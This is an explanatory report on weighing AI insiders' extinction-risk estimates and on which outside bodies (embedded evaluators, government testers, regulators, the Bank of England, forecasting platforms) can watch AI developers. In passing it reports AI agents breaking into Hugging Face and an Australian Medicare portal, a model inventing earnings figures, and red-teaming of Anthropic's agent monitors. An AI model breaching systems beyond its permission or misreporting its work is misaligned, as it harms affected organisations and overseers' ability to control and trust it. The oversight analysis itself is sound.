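Nobody can check estimates of extinction risk directly, but people with a good record on other questions might deserve more trust. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, accuracy had almost no measurable link with beliefs about long-term risk. This weakens the case for siding with either the most or the least worried people based on their track records.

Even a clear link would change the estimates only modestly. The tournament's median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Someone who trusted both groups equally would have estimated about 1.7%. On the four AI questions that have resolved, the specialists gave the actual outcomes about 2.5 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Progress on the four is correlated, so it is reasonable to count them as one result.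 That person would then give the specialists' view a weight of about 72%, which raises the extinction estimate to about 2.3%.

This calculation assumes that people who forecast benchmarks well are equally good at forecasting extinction, which favors the specialists. It also supports only a figure near 3%, well below the 10% or 50% that some insiders give.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 biosecurity study shows more clearly what insiders can add. In it, experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model already had.

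The experts were wrong about the current state of AI. Taken literally, their answers implied that the annual risk was already about 1.5%, five times as high as they had thought. But on learning of o3's score, they might instead have decided that the test mattered less than they had assumed. OpenAI's staff were better placed to know what o3 could do, but no one can learn from a model's test score how many people want to start an epidemic or how quickly health services would contain one.

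### Reasons to defer, and reasons not to

Private evidence is the best reason to listen to insiders. For example, OpenAI's staff knew about GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research 11 weeks before the company told the public. Such evidence can reveal dangers that outsiders would otherwise learn about late or never. But it can't explain most of the figures insiders give. Irving and Nanda have both worked at Google DeepMind, yet one puts the chance of extinction at about half while the other says only that it is at least 10%. They have probably seen much of the same evidence, so they must interpret it differently. Most of their concern is also about models that nobody has built yet.

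Some people trust insiders' warnings because they seem to go against the speakers' interests. Companies rarely say that their own products may kill everyone. Coxon gave up his job, insisted that the fear of extinction "is not a marketing stunt" and said that executives sound calmer in the press than in private (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Hubinger said that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one, which would be poor advertising for the company.

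Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, thinks the warnings serve the companies' interests. He calls the extinction scenarios science fiction and says they help the leading companies recruit certain kinds of people (CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026)). A product that could end the world also sounds powerful, which may appeal to investors. If a company benefits from a warning, that is a reason to give the warning less weight, but not a reason to believe it is false. One of Palisade's interviewees, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encourages viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

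A speaker's sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity than the wording of the warning. An employee who resigns gives up much more than one who signs a statement that the chief executive has also signed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that company leaders increasingly agree that AI may soon need to slow down but say that none of them can do it alone. Each company would lose less in a joint slowdown because its rivals would slow down too, and the leader might keep its lead. Irving thinks companies exaggerate this problem and could stop on their own. Stopping alone would be much stronger evidence of a company's fear than any public statement.

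Self-selection is a serious objection to insiders' figures, because people choose their employers and decide whether to speak out. AI Impacts has a good answer to the same objection about its 2023 survey, in which respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate of the risk, 5%, as everyone else. So concern is not limited to people drawn to the subject by fear. But this finding supports the moderate estimates of researchers in general, not the higher ones from some company staff.

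Colleagues can also adopt each other's estimates. Ten colleagues who read the same essays and all say 10% provide much less evidence than ten strangers who reach that figure independently. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI company. If so, a listener who treats it as a measured risk, like the failure rate of an aircraft part, misunderstands the speaker. Insiders might reply that they agree because they have seen the same evidence, and that *Pacing the Frontier* drew support from fierce competitors. The companies' cultures also differ. Coxon says many people at OpenAI have not absorbed how much is at stake, while people at Anthropic understand it but feel unable to leave the race.

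The hardest problem in judging these estimates is that no AI catastrophe has occurred to test them against. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", but he also said that nobody knows how to estimate it. A sceptic who says 0.01% has no better record on such events than an insider who says 10%, and also needs an argument for the number.

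### Deferring on one step at a time

Outsiders can break an insider's estimate into steps and defer on those the insider knows more about. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September, expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if companies build it without better alignment. He says that "most people could die" as a result. A full estimate therefore combines the chances that companies build such a system, that people lose control of it, and that this kills most people.

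The numbers below are invented to show how the choice of steps matters.

| | Insider | Outsider | Outsider who defers on the first step | Outsider who defers on the first two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies build superintelligence by 2040 | 80% | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| People then lose control of it | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Most people then die | 40% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Overall chance | 12.8% | 1% | 2% | 8% |

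Insiders have earned the most trust on the first step, because specialists have forecast AI's abilities better than superforecasters have, though their forecasts were still too low. Deferring to insiders on that step only doubles this outsider's estimate, to 2%. Deferring to them on loss of control as well raises it to 8%, so most of the disagreement in this example is about control. Insiders have useful evidence about control from tests of how models behave, but the tests involve today's models, and developers decide how much of the evidence to publish.

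Insiders are often outside their field on the last step. Coxon has said it is very difficult to describe specific ways in which AI would end humanity. In a 2025 report described by CityNews, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, examined some of the scenarios. They concluded that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the systems that control them have strict safeguards. They warned that this could change if governments make AI part of the decision to launch, or if it gains unauthorised access. An expert on nuclear command systems would probably be a better guide to that risk than someone who trains language models.

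## Which outside institutions watch the whole system, and what can each see?

No outside institution watches all of AI, but evaluators, government testers, researchers, regulators and central banks each watch part of it. Developers that let evaluators study their unreleased models also limit what those evaluators may publish. People who are free to compare companies mostly have to rely on public information. The table lists the main institutions, except the agencies and pollsters that survey how many people use AI.

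| Institution | What it observes | Source of its data | Typical delay before the public hears | Dependence on AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded assessors, such as METR | Unreleased models, tests and records at one company | The company | Weeks to months | High, because the company grants access and can remove details |
| Government testers, such as the UK AI Security Institute | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards in several companies' models | Their own tests | Weeks to months | Medium, because early access is voluntary |
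| Epoch AI | Benchmark scores, computing power, data centres and revenue | Its own tests, public documents and satellite images | Days to months | Low to medium |
| International AI Safety Report and Stanford AI Index | Research and statistics on the whole field | Published work, including the companies' own | Months to over a year | Medium, through the companies' figures |
| Incident databases | Harm that somebody reports | News stories and volunteers | Days to years | Low, but they miss what companies keep private |
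| Regulators in California and the EU | Serious incidents | Reports that the law requires | Up to 15 days for the regulator, often much longer for the public | High, because the company has to notice the incident first |
| Competition authorities | Contracts, ownership and market power | Documents that the law lets them demand | A year or more | Low |
| Central banks, such as the Bank of England | Borrowing and links between lenders | Bank supervision and market data | Up to six months | Low |
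| Forecasting platforms | Expectations about future events | Volunteers, paid experts and AI systems | None for a forecast, months or years for its score | Low to medium |

### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with staff-like access at an AI company. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators.

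Anthropic compares the assessors to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that Anthropic calls the comparison imperfect. Bank examiners work for an authority that can punish the bank, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own assessors.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive their developers, Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses the inner workings of models. The table compares the terms that are clearest.

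| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and staff | Six people, from October | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors, but without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, plus selected alignment tests and records |
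| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages its staff to share information | Employees whom OpenAI has approved | Researchers who can explain the tests |
| What the company can remove | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the assessor can't publish | Anthropic has no veto over findings on risks, incidents or its practices | Anything learned from staff, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | Results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

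Clubic and CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* report METR's terms, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports Apollo's. Transluce describes its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which states that its access isn't "employee-like". All three evaluators can tell readers whether removed material affected their conclusions. Under the rules in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication.

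METR has clearly better terms at Anthropic than Apollo or Transluce has at OpenAI. For example, under the rule on conversations at OpenAI, if an engineer told Apollo that a team had skipped a safety test to meet a launch date, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo found other proof. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal, so readers would know that something was missing but not what it was.

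An employee might not speak up at all. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if someone OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with the Hugging Face inquiry, apparently for improperly sharing information with outside collaborators. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they give other employees reason to be careful.

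OpenAI's agreements with METR and Goodfire are narrow in other ways. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, though OpenAI acknowledges that METR proposed a broader survey. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which thezvi thinks is close to contract work. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told the radio station that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages either. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

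These terms are recent and may change again. On 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story. Anthropic answered that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. Anthropic still approves the reports of newer evaluators. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing what the company has written about chemical and biological weapons, can't publish without Anthropic's consent.

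### What readers can check

METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, which began before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it, shows how much a company can remove from a published assessment. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

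METR also used its access to disagree publicly with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold by then, a judgement nobody could have made without inside access.

A committee of British MPs asked Anthropic about the redactions. On 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused to send the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). Everyone else therefore has to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't examine. This is still better than having to trust only Anthropic's reading, because METR takes no payment from the companies it studies.

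Protecting secrets also makes it harder to compare companies. Clubic reports that even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. Reuters' sources described proposals to stop assessors inside one developer from working at another at the same time. METR could end up with one team that knows how far Anthropic has got and another that knows how far OpenAI has got, with no way to combine what they know.

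METR came closer to a cross-company view earlier in the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside the companies would act against their developers' intentions. An exercise like this can reveal a weakness that several companies share without any of them knowing. But all four companies had to agree to take part, and none was Chinese.

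### Government testers

Governments can put rival companies' models through the same test. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, first did so together in 2024, when they compared an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an older Sonnet and two OpenAI models. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the updated model completed 90% of hacking tasks at a non-expert level and 36% at an apprentice level. The institutes tested it before its release but published their results about four weeks afterward.

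The American institute had access because Anthropic and OpenAI had signed voluntary agreements, so a developer that expected bad results could decline. Open-weight models can be tested without the developer's agreement, since anyone can download them. In September 2025 the American centre published tests of DeepSeek's models and judged them to be behind leading American ones. The centre belongs to the Department of Commerce, which promotes American industry, so it wasn't neutral in that comparison.

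Government testers mainly learn what a model can do when someone tries hard to misuse it, and they don't learn how many people are trying. Their priorities can also change with the government. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025, and the United States dropped "Safety" from its institute's name that June.

Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, wants more countries, especially China, to cooperate on testing models before and after release. Nobody outside China has comparable access to unreleased Chinese models.

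### Researchers who cover the whole field

Epoch AI can do most of its work without anyone's permission. It tests models once they are on sale, collects published revenue figures, and tracks data centre construction through permits and satellite images. It can therefore compare companies that would never share their records with each other. Its estimates are less reliable where companies publish nothing, and outsiders' overestimates of the computation behind Claude show how wrong such estimates can be. Epoch AI also built its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, with funding from OpenAI.

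The *International AI Safety Report* takes longer to produce but covers more. Over 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, review published research on what AI can do, what could go wrong and which safeguards work. More than 30 countries and international bodies support it. The 2026 edition appeared in February, five months before the Hugging Face break-in, so anyone relying on it in the autumn would have missed the year's most important evidence about AI agents.

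Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics, has a similar delay. Its 2025 edition counted 233 AI incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before. The count came from the AI Incident Database, where volunteers and editors record harms, mostly from news stories. An incident from January 2024 usually had to appear in the news and then in the database before the index could include it, and the index came out 15 months later, in April 2025.

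Unlike a developer's own records, incident databases can include harm from any company's product. But they can't include what nobody outside a company knows. The case of OpenAI's model that invented earnings figures in May 2026 would probably never have reached a newspaper if OpenAI had not published it. A rising incident count may also mean that journalists have become more interested in AI.

Compilers also repeat each other. If OpenAI announces a number of users, the Safety Report cites it, the AI Index cites the Safety Report, and a newspaper cites all three, then all four documents rely on OpenAI's count. Compilers add much more by comparing separate measurements than by repeating a company's own.

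### What the law makes companies report

Developers used to decide for themselves whether to report an incident. The EU's AI Act has required the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026.

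| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations | Makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they must report | Death or injury after theft of a model or loss of control over it, harm from a catastrophic risk, and deception of the developer that greatly raises such a risk | Deaths, serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
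| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| How soon | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay". A voluntary code sets limits of two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What the public learns about incidents | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 | No routine publication |

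The largest developers in California must also publish their safety frameworks and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. No other outside institution is entitled to that information from several rivals.

Neither law would have done much about OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal. Nobody died or got hurt, so California's law probably did not cover it, and the portal was outside the EU. Even with a 15-day reporting deadline for every breach, the government would have heard at most 25 days sooner, and OpenAI would still have taken six to ten weeks to notice the breach.

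By Anthropic's count, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so California's rules for individual models may not apply to them. Anthropic would still be covered as a company if it has trained even one larger model. Most of the 2026 models would probably exceed the EU's lower threshold. Lawmakers chose computation as a rough measure of danger, but developers have since found ways to build better models with less of it.

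Courts can sometimes obtain more than regulators. California's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" when announcing the state's lawsuit against OpenAI in November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI had published 19 cases a month earlier. The two counts probably use different definitions, and the state has an interest in a high number. But the lawsuit lets the state demand internal records, and a judge can decide what they show.

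### Borrowing that no developer can add up

On 26 November 2026 the Bank of England warned about a system-wide trend that no AI company could have measured alone. Hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest data centres, were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt during the year. Milliken and Seers report that the AI sector as a whole was issuing more debt than most governments, including Britain's, borrow in a year. The Bank described the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thought trouble in one area was increasingly likely to spread to others.

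Financing is circular when money returns to its source. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, and the developer spends it all on the chip maker's products, the chip maker reports $10 billion in sales and the developer reports $10 billion in investment. No outside customer has paid anything. An analyst who reads only one company's accounts could easily mistake this for strong demand.

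Borrowing can also be hard to see, because companies have raised billions more through deals that don't appear as debt on their own balance sheets. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* gives a $32 billion deal to fund SpaceX's access to chips as the latest example. The article puts the hyperscalers' total financial exposure above $4 trillion. Nvidia has promised to support some of its customers' financing, so a problem at one of them could also hurt Nvidia.

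A developer knows only its own part of this. Anthropic knew that it had made $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, but not how much its suppliers had borrowed on the basis of those commitments, or whether the same lenders had financed OpenAI's suppliers. One investment fund might have lent to both sets of suppliers. If OpenAI's revenue were lower than expected and its supplier missed a payment, the fund might stop lending to Anthropic's supplier too, and Anthropic could lose a data centre even though its own forecasts had been right. The Bank can see such links better because it supervises lenders and collects data from many markets.

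The Bank of England's view has changed as AI companies have borrowed more. In July, its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described the pace of investment as historically unprecedented but found little evidence that AI companies were crowding out other borrowers. By November, worries about AI companies had pushed major share indices down by 4% to 6% over three months. The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that the effects on other markets had so far been limited.

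The Bank reports only twice a year, and it doesn't supervise the American technology companies that do most of the borrowing. It calls the financing opaque, which implies that it can't trace all of it. It also gave no probability or date for a crisis, so nobody can score its warning as a forecast.

Competition authorities have stronger powers to examine private contracts. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to disclose information about their partnerships. A year later, its staff reported that cloud companies had gained shares and rights to revenue from the developers they backed, and that the developers had to spend much of the investment on their backers' cloud services. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have read the other's contract. But the deals were between one and five years old by the time the report appeared.

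### Forecasting platforms and AI forecasters

Forecasting platforms like Metaculus can ask about matters that no institution is responsible for, such as whether a government will seize control of an AI company. They collect opinions rather than new evidence, so their forecasters can draw on little beyond the public record. But published forecasts are easy to check later, which makes the platforms more accountable than most of the institutions that watch AI.

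AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people, at least on standard questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's test, ForecastBench, uses two kinds of question. Software generates some from sources such as share prices, economic statistics and Wikipedia, and the others come from prediction platforms. AI systems matched superforecasters on the software-generated questions in May 2026. On the platform questions, which more often need judgement about one-off events, a system from Cassi AI has since ranked above the superforecasters' median.

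The ranking doesn't show that Cassi's system is better. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the margins of error overlap substantially for many of the leading systems, and considers the results more consistent with equal accuracy than with an AI lead. The contest also lets systems use tools and added information, so a system could look up a platform's current odds and start from the combined judgement of the people who forecast there.

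The test provides much less evidence about long-range forecasting. A new system joins the main ranking after 50 days, so its first position depends on questions that resolved within weeks. Forecasting an exchange rate next month may need quite different skills from forecasting the effect of AI on employment in 2035, and no current AI system has existed long enough to have a ten-year record.

Conditional questions are harder still to score, although they are the ones governments most need answered. A platform might ask how many serious AI incidents will occur in 2028 if Congress passes a licensing law. If Congress doesn't pass one, the question can't be scored. With 200 such questions and a 10% chance that each condition is met, only about 20 could be scored. On MacKay's figures for even-odds questions, a perfect forecaster judged on 20 questions would still lose about a third of the time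 to a rival whose forecasts were always ten points off. Even if the law passes, the outcome doesn't show what would have happened without it.

Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind are among the leaders on ForecastBench. A government that asked the best AI forecasters which company will lead next year might therefore be asking a system built by one of the competitors. That could be harmless, since anyone can score the answers, but a slight bias would take years to detect.

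### Small staffs and the companies' money

Outside evaluators have far fewer people than the companies they study. The three evaluators who investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in had too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. This problem will probably grow as the companies' own agents produce more records.

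A small team can still find problems that a large company has missed. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that Anthropic's own testing was incomplete, though it doesn't show how many vulnerabilities remain.

Financial independence is a harder problem. METR relies on donations and accepts no fees, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that AI companies give it free use of their models, which it needs for research and engineering as well as evaluation. A company that disliked METR's findings could withdraw both the free use and METR's access. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which suggests that this risk hasn't silenced it, though outsiders can't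 know what it might have written without these ties.

Anthropic's agreement with the consulting company Accenture raises more doubt about evaluators' independence. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a reason to keep customers confident in the technology. Anthropic's own requirements for evaluators include independence from the company they evaluate. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

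British banks must pay an annual fee to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises them, and they can't choose a different regulator if they dislike its findings. A similar charge on AI developers would let evaluators hire more people without depending on any one company's goodwill. This would need a law, which would also have to give evaluators a right of access to the companies, because funding alone wouldn't guarantee it.
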